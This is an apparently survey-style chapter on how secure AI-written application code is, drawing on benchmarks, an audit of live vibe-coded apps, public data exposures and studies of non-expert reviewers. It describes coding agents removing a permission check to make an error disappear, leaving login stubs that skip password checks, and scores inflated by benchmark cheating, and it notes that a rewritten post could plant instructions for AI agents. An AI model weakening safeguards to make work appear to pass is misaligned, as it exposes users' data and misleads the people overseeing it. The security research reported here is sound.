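Studies of insecure AI-written code go back to 2021, when Pearce and colleagues published *Asleep at the Keyboard?*. They tested GitHub Copilot in 89 situations where a known type of flaw could easily arise, and about 40% of the resulting 1,689 programs were vulnerable. Chen and colleagues still cite this figure, but it is a poor baseline for today's agents because the study didn't test whether the programs did their job, and Copilot at that time only completed fragments of code as a programmer typed.

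Veracode, a company that sells security testing, has the longest series of repeated measurements. It gives models ordinary coding requests in four programming languages, without mentioning security, and checks the answers for four kinds of flaw. In July 2025, about 55% of answers passed. Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) again reported about 55%. *LLMs are getting smarter but not safer* (Veracode, 2026) reported 56% in July 2026, although nearly all the code was free of syntax errors by then. In October 2026, Veracode (2026) announced the first real improvement, to an average of 62%, with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol tied for the highest score at 73%.

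The improvement is uneven. *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy* (Vonk, 2026), a blogger's reading of the October results, reports that models were already good at avoiding weak cryptography and SQL injection (which targets databases), and that their pass rates for both stayed almost flat, at about 87% and 84%. The pass rate for cross-site scripting, in which a visitor types code into a form and the site later runs it in someone else's browser, rose only from 15% to 18%. On the booking site, a malicious "reason for visit" could run on the owner's screen with the owner's access. These three changes are too small to raise the average by six points, so most of the gain must have come from the remaining category, log injection, in which a visitor's text forges entries in the program's own records.

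Veracode has an interest in alarming results, and its series tests single answers from models, not agents that can run and revise their work. Its reported scores are also inconsistent. The October announcement says that 73% beat a previous high of 68%, but Veracode (2025) had reported 72% for GPT-5 Mini a year earlier on what it described as the same 80-task test. Either the scoring changed or somebody overlooked the older result. If the older result stands, the top score has risen one point in a year.

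SusVibes provides better evidence because it measures function and security on the same tasks. Endor Labs, another security company, has run newer agents on an earlier, 200-task version of the benchmark. In April 2026, Endor Labs' *Agent Security League* reported that Claude Opus 4.6 in the code editor Cursor produced working code on 84.4% of tasks and code that was also secure on 7.8%. The newest security scores, from September 2026, are much higher. Haynes (2026), in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*, reports that Claude Fable 5.1 produced working code on 87.2% of tasks and code that was also secure on 37.4%. The corresponding figures for GPT-6 Astra are 82.1% and 34.1%.

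The agent program around the model affects these scores a lot. Compagna (2026), in *Claude Fable 5, take two*, reports that Fable 5 scored 29% on security in Cursor, about ten points more than in Claude Code. The fairest way to follow the trend is to keep the agent program fixed, so the table shows six Claude models all running in Claude Code, in the order Endor Labs tested them. The figures for the first three models come from Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* and the rest from Haynes. The last column is the difference between the first two.

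| Model | Works | Works and is secure | Secure share of working code | Works but has the flaw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 45.3% | 6.1% | 13% | 39.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2% | 10.6% | 14% | 67.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73.7% | 14.5% | 20% | 59.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.0 | 60.3% | 19.6% | 32% | 40.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 44% | 41.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% | 49.8% |

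Between Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.6, function improved by 33 percentage points and security by less than five. The gap then narrowed somewhat. Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 produced working code equally often, but Opus 5's code was secure more than twice as often. OpenAI's models show a similar change. *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (Compagna, 2026) found that GPT-6 Astra beat its predecessor by 14.5 points on function and 14.0 on security in the same agent program. In 2026, security has been improving about as fast as function in percentage points and faster in proportion, but it started very low.

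The last column shows that, of every 100 requests, 39 led to working code with the flaw for Sonnet 4 and 50 did for Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1's working code is much safer on average, but it produces working code far more often. It failed visibly on only 13 requests, compared with 55 for Sonnet 4, and a feature that visibly fails doesn't go into use. For an overseer who accepts whatever works, better agents have so far meant more sound features and also somewhat more flawed ones.

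There are reasons to be cautious about the exact numbers. The repairs are public, so an agent may remember one from training or find it in the project's history, in which case its score is weak evidence of how it would handle new code. Endor Labs checks for this and removes confirmed cases, of which there were 38 for Opus 5, 17 for Fable 5.1 and none for GPT-6 Astra. It also leaves out tasks whose security tests require details that nobody could reasonably guess. The rules have changed over time, and Endor Labs' *Recall not reasoning* describes corrections made after cheating and scoring errors had inflated some results. For Fable 5.1, Compagna gives a security score of 36.9% and Haynes gives 37.4%, a difference of one task. These problems don't explain a rise from 6% to 37%, but they make small gaps between models unreliable and prevent direct comparison with the scores in the original paper.

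A separate study in July 2026 found a similar gap. Lagonsin (2026), in *AI coding models make working code, not secure code*, reports that Ilya Kabanov of The Weather Report tested four models on 200 tasks, each designed to provoke a flaw, with funding from the security company Checkmarx. The models produced working code 83% to 95% of the time, compared with 44% to 61% for an earlier generation, but only 24% to 36% of their answers both worked and avoided the flaw. These ranges imply that more than half of each model's working code was flawed.

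Haynes notes that about 42% of the working code from both Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra was secure, and suggests that this reflects the difficulty of the problem more than a weakness of either model, since they come from different companies. The figure may have plateaued, as Opus 5 was already at 44%, but it was 14% for a model tested in March, so there is little reason yet to think it will stay at this level.

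All of these tests score one feature or one answer at a time, and an application has many. If each sensitive feature has a probability q of hiding a flaw, and the flaws are independent, the chance that an application with n such features has at least one is

1 − (1 − q)^n

If an application has 20 sensitive features and each has a 5% chance of a flaw, the chance of at least one flaw is 64%. At 2% per feature, it is 33%. Real flaws are probably not independent, because an agent that omits a permission check on one page may well omit it on the next. Flawless applications would then be more common than the formula implies, and flawed applications would have more flaws.

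## What audits and breaches of live applications have found

*Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) audited 200 live applications, rather than single benchmark tasks, and confirmed 1,186 vulnerabilities. It found at least one in 182 of the applications (91.0%) and rated 65.77% of the vulnerabilities High or Critical.

### How the audit chose its applications

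Applications don't come labelled as vibe-coded, so Deng and colleagues searched GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, for traces that two popular tools leave behind. Projects made with Claude Code often contain a settings folder named .claude, and the code of web pages made with Lovable lists Lovable as the author. They found 74,800 projects and dropped those that were very small, very large, barely documented or meant as tutorials, which left 38,078.

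They then looked at each project's history. Programmers save their work in batches called commits, and many coding agents sign the commits they make. A project counted as vibe-coded if AI had made the first commit, at least 90% of all commits, and at least 90% of the changed lines of code. That left 9,041 applications.

The median application has 8,254 lines of code in 100 files, and just over eight days passed between its first and last commits. About 96% of the applications are web applications, and 984 of those had a working public address. The audit covered a random sample of 200 of those 984.

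### From 11,150 reports to 1,186 vulnerabilities

AI agents did the first round of auditing. Deng and colleagues paired each of two agents (Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GitHub Copilot with GPT-5.3-Codex) with each of two sets of security instructions, so each application went through four audits. The audits produced 11,150 reports.

Deng and colleagues merged the many reports that described the same flaw in different words and removed flaws that AI hadn't introduced, which left 2,125 candidates. Another AI agent then traced whether a visitor's input could reach the vulnerable code, looked for protections along the way and tried a harmless attack on the live site. It discarded 838 candidates. Two of the researchers, both with security expertise, independently examined the other 1,287 and kept the 1,186 that both judged exploitable.

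Four AI auditors may report the same flaw four times, so the fall from 11,150 to 2,125 doesn't mean that they were usually wrong. But 44% of the distinct candidates then failed the checks. A vibe coder who ran the same audits on her own site could expect nearly half the entries on her list to be unconfirmed.

The AI auditors seem to have missed little. Two outside security researchers examined 20 of the applications without seeing the earlier reports and found nothing new. If the AI auditors had missed a flaw that a human would find in 15% of applications, a sample of 20 would have only about a 4% chance (0.85^20) of including none of those applications, so the true share is probably lower. The AI auditors also found 95.7% of the known flaws in Juice Shop, a deliberately insecure application for security training.

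### How many flaws, and how serious

The audited applications had an average of 5.93 vulnerabilities each. Those with up to 5,000 lines of code averaged 2.1, and those with more than 20,000 averaged 12.4. But the small applications had more vulnerabilities for their size, with 0.85 per 1,000 lines, almost four times the rate in the largest. The physiotherapist's booking site would probably be near the small end of this range.

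The flaws were also clustered. Of the 200 applications, 18 had no flaws, whereas only about three would have had none if the flaws had been spread at random among applications of the same size. This suggests that agents tend to repeat their omissions, although some builders may have been more careful than others.

Deng and colleagues rated severity by OWASP's method, which combines the likelihood of an attack with the harm it would do. They rated 18.47% of the flaws Critical, 47.30% High and 9.36% Low. The Critical and High flaws total 780, or almost four per application. The 91.0% figure, though, counts every application with a confirmed flaw, however minor.

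Broken access control was the most common kind of vulnerability, with 339 cases in 64.0% of the applications. About 77% of these cases were in server code, which someone trying out the site in a browser never sees. The earlier calculation about the booking site assumed that 30% of such sites lacked a permission check, and that figure may have been too low. Injection affected 54.0% of the applications, and faulty login or identity checks affected 51.5%.

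Some of the flaws exposed real people's information. A permission flaw in one healthcare provider's platform revealed a large volume of customer data. Deng and colleagues also found a command injection flaw that would have let an attacker take full control of the server.

### Eight ways a flaw gets in

To find out how the flaws arose, two of the researchers read the faulty code, its comments and the commits that produced it, then sorted the 1,186 vulnerabilities into eight failure modes. Deng and colleagues don't give a severity figure for hallucination, but their totals imply that eight of the 13 hallucination flaws were serious.

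| Failure mode | What happens | Flaws | Share of all flaws | Rated High or Critical |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden security rules | The agent omits a safeguard nobody asked for | 658 | 55.5% | 58% |
| Demo-oriented design | The design includes a shortcut fit only for a demonstration | 174 | 14.7% | 79% |
| Incomplete change propagation | A safeguard covers some parts of the program but not others | 110 | 9.3% | 66% |
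| Function-fix side effects | A repair weakens a safeguard to make an error go away | 100 | 8.4% | 77% |
| User-dependent security | The agent leaves a safety step to a user who doesn't know about it | 72 | 6.1% | 67% |
| Forgotten obligations | Temporary code goes live unfinished | 50 | 4.2% | 90% |
| Hallucination | A safeguard relies on something the agent made up | 13 | 1.1% | 62% |
| Insecure instructions | The agent follows an instruction to do something unsafe | 9 | 0.8% | 100% |

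Hidden security rules are unstated security requirements, and breaking them caused more flaws than all other causes combined. One application inserted text from an outside service into a web page without first making any code in it harmless, so an attacker could run a script in a visitor's browser. The missing permission check on the booking site would also fall into this category.

This category may be so large partly because the researchers had the code and its history but not the conversations between users and agents. A comment or an earlier version of the code can reveal a shortcut or a bad repair, but there are few clues about why a safeguard was never added. Some of the 658 flaws may therefore have had other causes, including requests that the agent ignored. Insecure instructions are probably undercounted for the same reason. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that they could identify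 these only when someone had saved the instruction in the project or mentioned it in a comment.

Forgotten obligations were much rarer but were serious nine times out of ten. In one live application, the login code never checked the password. A Python version for the booking site might look like this:

```python
@app.post("/login")
def log_in():
    email = request.form["email"]
    password = request.form["password"]
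    patient = find_patient(email)
    # TODO: check the password once we store passwords
    start_session(patient)
    return redirect("/appointments")
```

The program reads the password the patient typed but never uses it. The line beginning with # is a note to programmers, which the computer ignores. The real application's database had nowhere to store passwords yet, so the code temporarily let everyone in, and nobody finished it. On the booking site, anyone who knew a patient's email address could log in as that patient.

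The owner would type her own password, get in and conclude that the login worked. She could find the flaw in seconds by typing a wrong password, if she thought to check whether the login keeps people out.

Function-fix side effects are flaws introduced during the repeated repairs that make up most of vibe coding. In one application, logging in through Supabase, a service that hosts databases and handles logins, produced an error. The attempted fix added a second login method with a fixed username and password written into the code.

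A similar thing could happen on the booking site even if the agent had included the permission check at first. Suppose the owner complains that she gets "Not found" when she opens a patient's appointment. The agent might make this change, where a minus sign marks a deleted line:

```diff
 def show_appointment(number):
     patient = require_login()
     appointment = find_appointment(number)
-    if appointment.patient_id != patient.id:
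-        return "Not found", 404
     return show_page(appointment)
```

The owner and all patients can now open every appointment. A sound repair would have kept the check and added an exception for staff, but either repair would satisfy the owner because both remove the error she was getting.

In demo-oriented design, the shortcut is planned from the start. One application had a function named "encrypt" for the tokens that gave access to its users' accounts on another service. The function only encoded the tokens in Base64, which anyone can decode, and was marked in a comment as being for a demo.

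The agent may also add a safeguard in one place and omit it elsewhere. One application began requiring a valid API key for a new group of requests, but 11 older functions still accepted requests from anyone. Security can also fail when it depends on a step the user doesn't take. One application saved database backups in its project folder and relied on the user to keep them off GitHub. The user published them, exposing names, email addresses and scrambled passwords.

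The two rarest modes were hallucination and insecure instructions. In a case of hallucination, the code called an encryption function that doesn't exist. Other code handled the error silently, so the application went on storing secrets without effective encryption. In a case of insecure instructions, the agent followed a written guide's instructions to disguise an OpenAI key with a Caesar cipher, which replaces each character with one a little further along, and to publish the result.

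### What the audit leaves open

The audit selected projects by who wrote the code, regardless of whether anyone read it. A professional who checks every line before letting Claude Code commit it would look the same in the project's history as someone who never opened a file. Deng and colleagues think careful review was unlikely because the median application grew by about 1,000 lines a day. A professional could read that much, but most people probably wouldn't.

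It is also unknown how much the builders knew about programming. Claude Code is popular with professional programmers, and people who have never programmed are less likely to keep a public project on GitHub, so the sample probably includes many people who could have judged at least some of the code. The 91.0% figure is therefore not a failure rate for non-expert overseers, whose applications could be worse.

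The audit also cannot show that AI-written applications are less secure than human-written ones, because Deng and colleagues had no matched group of human-built applications. They list OWASP's much lower rate for broken access control beside their own, but warn that the two rates come from different kinds of applications and different methods. Four AI audits with access to the full source code would probably find many flaws in small human-built sites too. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, provides some evidence of a difference. In that study, a scanner found nearly four times as many new flaws per line in vibe-coded changes as in human-written ones.

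The 91.0% has a sampling error of about four percentage points either way, but the choice of applications matters more. All were open source and came from searches for two tools, although the main results were similar for both. An application counted as live if its address worked, whether or not anyone used it or trusted it with data. Many of the applications must also predate the strongest current agents, although GPT-5.6 models repeated sampled flaws about a quarter of the time in a replay experiment by Deng and colleagues.

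### Lovable's open databases

Documented exposures are weaker evidence of how common flaws are, because somebody has to look for them to find them. But they show what happens after an outsider finds a flaw in a live application, and whether its builder can fix it.

The best-known case concerns databases behind applications made with Lovable. Many web applications keep their database behind a server that decides what each visitor may see. In Lovable's applications, the page in the visitor's browser often sent requests directly to a database at Supabase, with a key that any visitor could read. This is safe only if the database has its own rules about which rows each visitor may read or change, known as row-level security. For the booking site, one such rule could look like this in SQL, the language of databases:

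```sql
create policy "own appointments" on appointments
  for select using (patient_id = auth.uid());
```

Row-level security can let logged-in patients read only the appointments that carry their own identifier. If it is off, anyone can alter a request that the page sends and retrieve the whole table.

In *Statement on CVE-2025-48757*, Palmer (2025) describes finding this flaw on March 20, 2025, in Linkable, a site that turned LinkedIn profiles into personal websites. He could read the email addresses of about 500 people. The next day he and a colleague, Kody Low, ran a script on 1,645 applications that Lovable featured in a public showcase. It found 303 data endpoints that lacked proper protection, in 170 of the applications (10.3%). The script visited only home pages and didn't log in, so it could have missed others.

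Palmer and Low worked for Replit, a competitor of Lovable, so they had an interest in the result. But on April 14 an engineer at Palantir, a data-analysis company, independently reported the same problem. Albergotti (2025) reported in *The hottest new vibe coding startup may be a sitting duck* that the engineer took 47 minutes to collect home addresses, personal debts and API keys from several Lovable-made sites.

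According to Palmer, Lovable at first denied that there was a problem with Linkable. On April 24, the company introduced a security scan that checked whether a database had any access rules, but not whether they were correct. A rule ending in "using (true)" would let everyone read everything and still pass the scan. On May 24, Palmer found that he could still read Linkable's data and add a record marked as paid without paying, even though a Lovable employee maintained the site. He published the flaw on May 29, 70 days after finding it.

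The public record, CVE-2025-48757, has a severity score of 9.3. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025) notes that Lovable disputes the record because each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their own application's data. In April, as Albergotti reported, Lovable had told users that what they built was "pretty much guaranteed to be secure", though it recommended a human security review for sensitive data. A customer who can't read an access rule is unlikely to meet that responsibility alone, and the early scan could have convinced them that they had already met it.

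### Moltbook and later exposures

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, went viral in January 2026. Its founder said publicly that he hadn't written a line of its code. *Hacking Moltbook*, a report by the cloud security company Wiz, says its researchers found a Supabase key in the code the site sent to browsers within minutes of browsing the site normally. Such keys are often public by design, but Moltbook's database had no row-level security, so the key gave access to the entire database.

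The database held 1.5 million tokens that would let an attacker take over agents' accounts, along with about 35,000 email addresses and thousands of private conversations. Some conversations contained keys for OpenAI's services, which their owners had shared believing the messages were private. Outsiders could also rewrite posts, so an attacker could have planted instructions for the AI agents that read them.

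The repair took several attempts. Wiz first contacted Moltbook at 21:48 UTC on January 31. Moltbook secured the tables containing the keys and email addresses at 23:29, and the private messages at 00:13. Wiz then found that it could still alter any post, and Moltbook blocked this at 00:44. At 00:50 Wiz found more open tables, one with over 29,000 email addresses. Moltbook made the last fix at 01:00, a little over three hours after the first message.

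The response was fast, but it depended on experts who kept testing after each fix. Someone who couldn't judge the code might well have stopped after the first fix, once the reported problem was gone. Another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, had found the open database independently. One of the Wiz researchers told Fortune (2026) that they had found the same exposure in many other vibe-coded applications.

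The following month, the entrepreneur Taimur Khan found 16 vulnerabilities, six of them critical, in an education application made with Lovable. In the worst, the login check was reversed, so it gave anonymous visitors full access and blocked people who had logged in, according to The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days*, an article mainly about a later incident. The application exposed 18,697 user records, including 4,538 student accounts. TechRadar reported that anyone could also delete accounts, send bulk emails and view students' submissions without logging in.

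Half of that mistake, the blocking of legitimate users, should have shown up in ordinary testing. Yet the application had more than 100,000 views on a page where Lovable showcased projects. SC Media's *Lovable platform faces scrutiny over app vulnerabilities and data leak* reports that Lovable again said users were responsible for addressing security issues before publishing.

Some applications leak data because nobody restricted access to them. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reported that Red Access, an Israeli security firm, found 380,000 publicly accessible applications and other items made with Lovable, Replit, Base44 and Netlify. About 5,000, or 1.3%, contained sensitive corporate data. Axios confirmed several cases, including a Brazilian bank's internal financial information and a British cabinet supplier's unredacted conversations with customers. Red Access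 said some of the tools made applications public unless the user changed a setting.

The platforms objected that a public application is not evidence of a security flaw. Replit's chief executive said users can make their applications private with one click, and Base44 said the owners of two of the applications had deliberately made them public. Lovable and Base44 also complained that Red Access hadn't given them the addresses they needed to investigate. The objection is reasonable for most of the 380,000 applications, which presumably belong on the public web, but the bank's finances should not have been there. An employee who knows that a page is online may still not realise that strangers can find it through Google, and they wouldn't necessarily have learned this from reading the code.

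The broadest survey so far suggests that open databases are still common on Lovable. *Lovable-Apps* (2026), published on the German AI site KIberblick, summarises a study by the Hamburg security firm Crissy Field and the newspaper Handelsblatt. Crissy Field found 159,041 Lovable projects from December 2025 to September 2026 in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and examined the 34,545 that used Supabase. Of those, 24,664 (71%) sent database entries to visitors who hadn't logged in, and 7,403 (21%) sent entries containing email addresses. One forum exposed more than 80,000 profiles.

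The 71% is not a rate of security flaws, because some applications, such as shops, have to show data to people who haven't logged in. The 21% is more worrying, although some of the addresses may be business contacts that were meant to be public. These figures can't show whether Lovable's applications have become safer since 2025, because Crissy Field counted what pages sent on the first visit, whereas Palmer and Low changed the pages' requests to see what else the database would release. Crissy Field's method would miss a database that releases private data only in response to a changed request.

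In all of these cases, outsiders rather than the applications' builders reported the security flaws. That partly reflects which cases become public, since a builder who finds a flaw can fix it without telling anyone.

### Flaws in the building platforms

A vibe coder also depends on the platform being secure, and reading every line of the generated code would not reveal a flaw there.

Orchids, a start-up founded in 2025, makes a tool that runs AI-written code on the user's computer. According to ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, a security researcher demonstrated a flaw in the tool by targeting a BBC journalist who was using it to make a game. The researcher got into the project, edited the code and gained access to the journalist's computer, without the journalist installing anything or taking any other action.

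The National CIO Review's *Vibe Coding Platform Security Flaw Allows Zero-Click Hack* names the researcher as Etizaz Mohsin, who had tried for weeks to warn Orchids. The company, which reportedly had fewer than ten employees, replied that it may have "missed" his messages among the many it received. The flaw put the builder's files at risk, whereas a missing permission check mostly harms users of the finished application.

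Besides the faults in its customers' applications, Lovable has had a flaw in its own platform. OECD's *Lovable AI App Builder Exposes Sensitive User Data via API Flaw* (2026) reports that the flaw gave outsiders access to source code, customer records and users' chats with the AI from thousands of projects. The Next Web reports that the exposure lasted 48 days. Lovable denied that this was a data breach. The cause was again a failure to check who was allowed to see what, this time in software from a company with its own engineers. Even an application with correct access rules could have been at risk if its owner had pasted a password into the chat.

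### CVE records traced to AI-written code

A research group at the Georgia Institute of Technology has tried to count the publicly recorded vulnerabilities that AI coding tools introduced. Its tracker, the Vibe Security Radar, starts from public security advisories and looks for the commit that fixed each flaw. It then traces the faulty lines to an earlier commit and checks that commit for signs of an AI tool, such as a line naming Claude as co-author. Finally, according to the tracker's site, an LLM examines whether that commit introduced the flaw or only touched the same file.

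Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* reported 74 confirmed cases in April 2026, of which 14 were critical and 25 high. About 18 dated from 2025 and the other 56 from the first three months of 2026. *Vibe Security Radar*, the public dashboard of Georgia Tech SSLab's tracker, lists 78 cases up to March 24, 2026, with 46,831 advisories scanned.

Hanqing Zhao, who founded the tracking project, described its count of 78 AI-caused vulnerabilities out of nearly 47,000 as a lower bound in The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*. Only 24% of the advisories came with a fix that the tracker could use. For the rest, the lack of an AI signature doesn't show that a human wrote the code.

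In Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, he estimated the true number in open-source projects at five to ten times the count, or roughly 400 to 700. His example was OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent built largely by vibe coding. OpenClaw has more than 300 security advisories, but the tracker could confirm AI involvement in only about 20 because the developers had removed most traces of the AI tools. The undercount for OpenClaw would be fifteenfold if AI wrote all of the faulty code and fivefold if it wrote a third. His estimate is reasonable, but one project is too little evidence for a precise figure.

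The monthly count of cases rose from six in January to 15 in February and 35 in March, partly because AI tools were writing more code. According to Zhao, Claude Code alone made over 4% of public commits on GitHub in one month. But OpenClaw accounted for about 20 of the 74 cases, so some of the growth may reflect closer scrutiny of one popular program. The counts are also an unreliable way to compare tools. Claude Code has the most cases largely because it adds a signature to its work, whereas Copilot's inline suggestions leave no trace.

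Even if this count were complete, it would not measure vibe coding, because a signature shows that an AI tool wrote the code but not whether someone reviewed it before accepting it. The tracker, like any count of CVE records, also misses most small vibe-coded sites.

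## How well people without the expertise can judge the work

Someone who can't read code can ask the agent to explain it in plain language and judge the explanation instead. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, tested how well this works for data analysis. They recruited ten people who worked in marketing, sales or business development and used marketing data at least once a month. None had worked as a programmer or data scientist.

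### Marketing staff and the AI analyst

Each participant judged eight analyses of the same data, 27 weeks of sales and marketing figures for an imaginary television company. An AI model, Llama 3.1 70B, had written and run the code for each analysis and explained the methods and results. Participants saw only the explanations, which Virk and Liu had edited by hand where they didn't match the code or were too technical. Vibe coders don't have someone to edit the explanations they get, so in this respect the test was easier than real life.

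Virk and Liu also encouraged suspicion. In a highlighted note on each task, they warned participants that the AI often made mistakes, some of them hard to notice. Participants had to restate the AI's method in their own words and then list its shortcomings. The three best performers earned a $6 bonus on top of the $8 fee.

The ten people found a range of real flaws, some of them technical, but they caught none consistently. Many were mentioned by only one person, and all ten people missed some flaws that could have led to a bad business decision.

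In one task, the AI had to find the prices, advertising and other conditions that would maximise sales. It considered only values the company had already tried, so it could never recommend spending more on advertising than before. Nobody objected to this, though a marketer could have done so without knowing statistics. In another task, the AI had to add variables that might help to predict sales. Nobody named one it should have added, such as a variable for the delayed effect of advertising. Most participants also failed to notice that an analysis of sudden sales peaks ignored the time of year.

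The participants were better at objecting to something in the explanation than at noticing something missing from it. This is a bad sign for vibe coding, because more than half of the vulnerabilities that Deng and colleagues found in live applications were cases where the agent had never added a safeguard.

Other mistakes came from not understanding what the explanation said. One analysis chose between two forecasting models by their mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between forecast and actual sales. It reported 133,936,095 for the better model. The square root gives a rough idea of how far off a typical forecast is:

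√133,936,095 ≈ 11,573

Whether that is a large error depends on the company's usual sales, which the explanation left out. A marketing associate saw no obvious flaw in this analysis. A chief marketing officer judged it better, complaining that nothing backed up the results.

Some objections were wrong. One participant wanted the AI to use more of the data for testing a model than for building it, although the AI had sensibly done the reverse. An agent that tries to please the user might act on a complaint like this and make the work worse.

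Virk and Liu didn't give the same test to data scientists, so the study can't show how much expertise would have helped. The model is also old. Current ones would avoid many of its mistakes, but people would be no better at finding those that remain, which may well be subtler.

### Clearer steps and listed alternatives

Virk and Liu suspected that the participants had overlooked the AI's decisions, which were hard to notice in paragraphs of text, or had accepted them because they couldn't think of an alternative. They ran a second survey of 18 people with similar jobs, in which each explanation was a list of separate steps. For half of the tasks each person saw, the list also gave two alternatives to each step. Nine people judged each version of each task.

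Laying out the explanation in steps seemed to help people notice only one of the flaws. The AI had to work out how much sales would rise at the best price between $800 and $1,200, but it tested only $1,000. Five of ten people noticed this in the first survey, and eight of nine noticed it in the second, which used the steps. Even if the layout made no difference, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in seven. The second survey also used newly generated AI answers, so the layout wasn't the only change.

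With the alternatives added, only four of nine people noticed the same flaw. On three of the eight tasks, including this one, people found more flaws without the alternatives. The alternatives were often technical and may have overwhelmed people. On four other tasks, people who saw the alternatives found the most flaws by a wide margin, even though the alternatives didn't point to those flaws. Virk and Liu suggest that seeing the alternatives may have prompted people to think harder, but they treat this as early evidence.

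Some participants recognised when an alternative was better than the AI's choice, and others didn't. Neither professional experience nor time spent on the task explained the difference. Some people had little patience for methods and wanted charts and recommendations instead, so a clearer explanation is unlikely to help them.

### What people at different skill levels check

In *From Prompting to Verification*, Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026) asked 162 vibe coders what they normally do, whereas Virk and Liu asked people to look for mistakes. A third of the vibe coders had no programming training, a third were novices who had taken courses or built small projects, and the rest had professional or academic programming experience. They rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the table shows the median ratings.

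| Statement | Non-developers | Novices | Professionals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Usually runs the code once to see if it works | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Tests or reviews the code carefully before use | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Asks the AI to find or fix its own mistakes | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Trusts code without fully understanding it | 3.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Prompts again after an error instead of debugging | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Sometimes gives up debugging because the code makes no sense | 4 | 3 | 2 |

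Only the last two rows show statistically significant differences between groups, and both concern what people do once they know something is wrong. Professionals are more willing to look for the cause in the code, while non-developers tend to ask the AI again, which may be sensible for someone who can't follow the code.

Respondents also reported how often they check AI-written code before using it. About 45% of the professionals answered "always", and a similar share of the novices answered "often". The non-developers' answers varied more, and only non-developers answered "never".

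Non-developers and professionals may mean different things by checking. A non-developer who says she tests code carefully has probably tried out the program, while a professional may have read the code or written tests. The survey didn't measure whether anyone's checks found faults.

All three groups agreed that vibe coding is useful for prototypes but often produces flawed code. Non-developers were as likely as professionals to agree that AI-written code can look correct but have deeper problems. Fawzy and colleagues call this a "perception–action gap" because people at every level are aware of the risks but differ in their ability to respond. This awareness may be shallow, because the survey asked only about flaws in general. Someone who had read a few headlines could agree with every statement without ever having heard of a missing permission check.

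Practice seems to matter more than how people labelled themselves. After accounting for how long people had been vibe coding and how many hours a week they spent on it and on other coding, the analysis no longer found significant differences in how the three groups checked their code. Each step up the scale of weekly hours spent on other coding was associated with 15% higher odds of checking more often. This may be because writing code teaches people to check it, or because careful people both write and check more code.

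The labels were not very stable either. Of 96 people who classified themselves twice, about four weeks apart, 25 chose a different group the second time. The most common tool was ChatGPT, which 75% used, and only one of the 54 non-developers used Cursor, so the results may not apply to people who let an agent build and publish a whole application.

### Early experiments on security

Older experiments tested whether AI help makes code less secure, and their results conflict. The participants could program, and they worked with models that wrote short pieces of code.

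In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave 47 people, mostly students, up to two hours for five small tasks. Everyone could search the web, and 33 of the participants also had an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex model. The table shows the share of answers to each task that were secure, including some that didn't work properly.

| Task | With assistant | Without assistant |
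| --- | --- | --- |
| Encrypt and decrypt text | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message to prove who sent it | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only | 12% | 29% |
| Add a record to a database | 36% | 50% |
| Format a number in C | 21% | 14% |

An insecure answer to the file task could seem fine. The function had to refuse any file outside a folder called /safedir, and the assistant often suggested checking that the file's address began with /safedir. The address /safedir/../patients.txt passes this check, but the two dots mean "go up one folder", so it leads to a file outside the folder. Someone who tested the function with two ordinary addresses, one inside the folder and one outside, would see it handle both correctly.

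On every task, people with the assistant rated their answers as more secure, on average, than people without it. Among those with the assistant, the people who trusted it most tended to give the least secure answers. On the file task, the average trust rating was 4.0 among people with insecure answers and 1.5 among those with secure answers, although the secure group had only about four people.

Security knowledge made some people more careful. On the database task, people without security experience copied 25% of the assistant's outputs into their answers, compared with 7% for people who had some. On the signing task, the two groups copied at almost the same rate.

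The evidence that the assistant made code less secure is weaker than it looks in the table, because the group without the assistant was so small that each person accounts for seven percentage points. After adjusting for programming experience and security training, Perry and colleagues found that the assistant roughly halved the odds of a secure answer across all tasks. That result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056), and no single task's result was significant after they corrected for testing five tasks.

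*Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2022) found little difference in severe flaws between code written with and without AI suggestions. In the study, 58 students wrote a shopping-list program in C over two weeks, half of them with suggestions from a smaller OpenAI model. The assisted students had slightly fewer severe flaws per line on average, and a statistical test indicated that their true rate was at most 10% higher than the other group's. Humans wrote 60% of the lines in the assisted students' code and introduced 63% of the flaws, so the model's lines were about as faulty as the students' own.

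The two experiments may conflict less than their main results suggest. Perry and colleagues also found no clear harm on their one task in C. The students in Sandoval and colleagues' experiment had far more time, ready-made tests, and suggestions that appeared as they typed, so they probably worked more closely with the code. Sandoval and colleagues didn't report how secure the students thought their code was, so their result doesn't contradict the finding about overconfidence.

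A larger and more recent experiment also found no clear effect on security. In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) asked 159 developers to build a small web application with user accounts, using the free version of Google's Gemini, the paid version or no AI. The code was about equally secure in all three groups, but developers with more programming experience wrote more secure code. Jost and colleagues conclude that Gemini can't fully replace that experience.

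None of these experiments included people who couldn't program or agents that build a whole application. Perry and colleagues warn that people may feel safer with AI help even when their code is no more secure, and this warning carries over best to vibe coding.

### When models learn from weak checks

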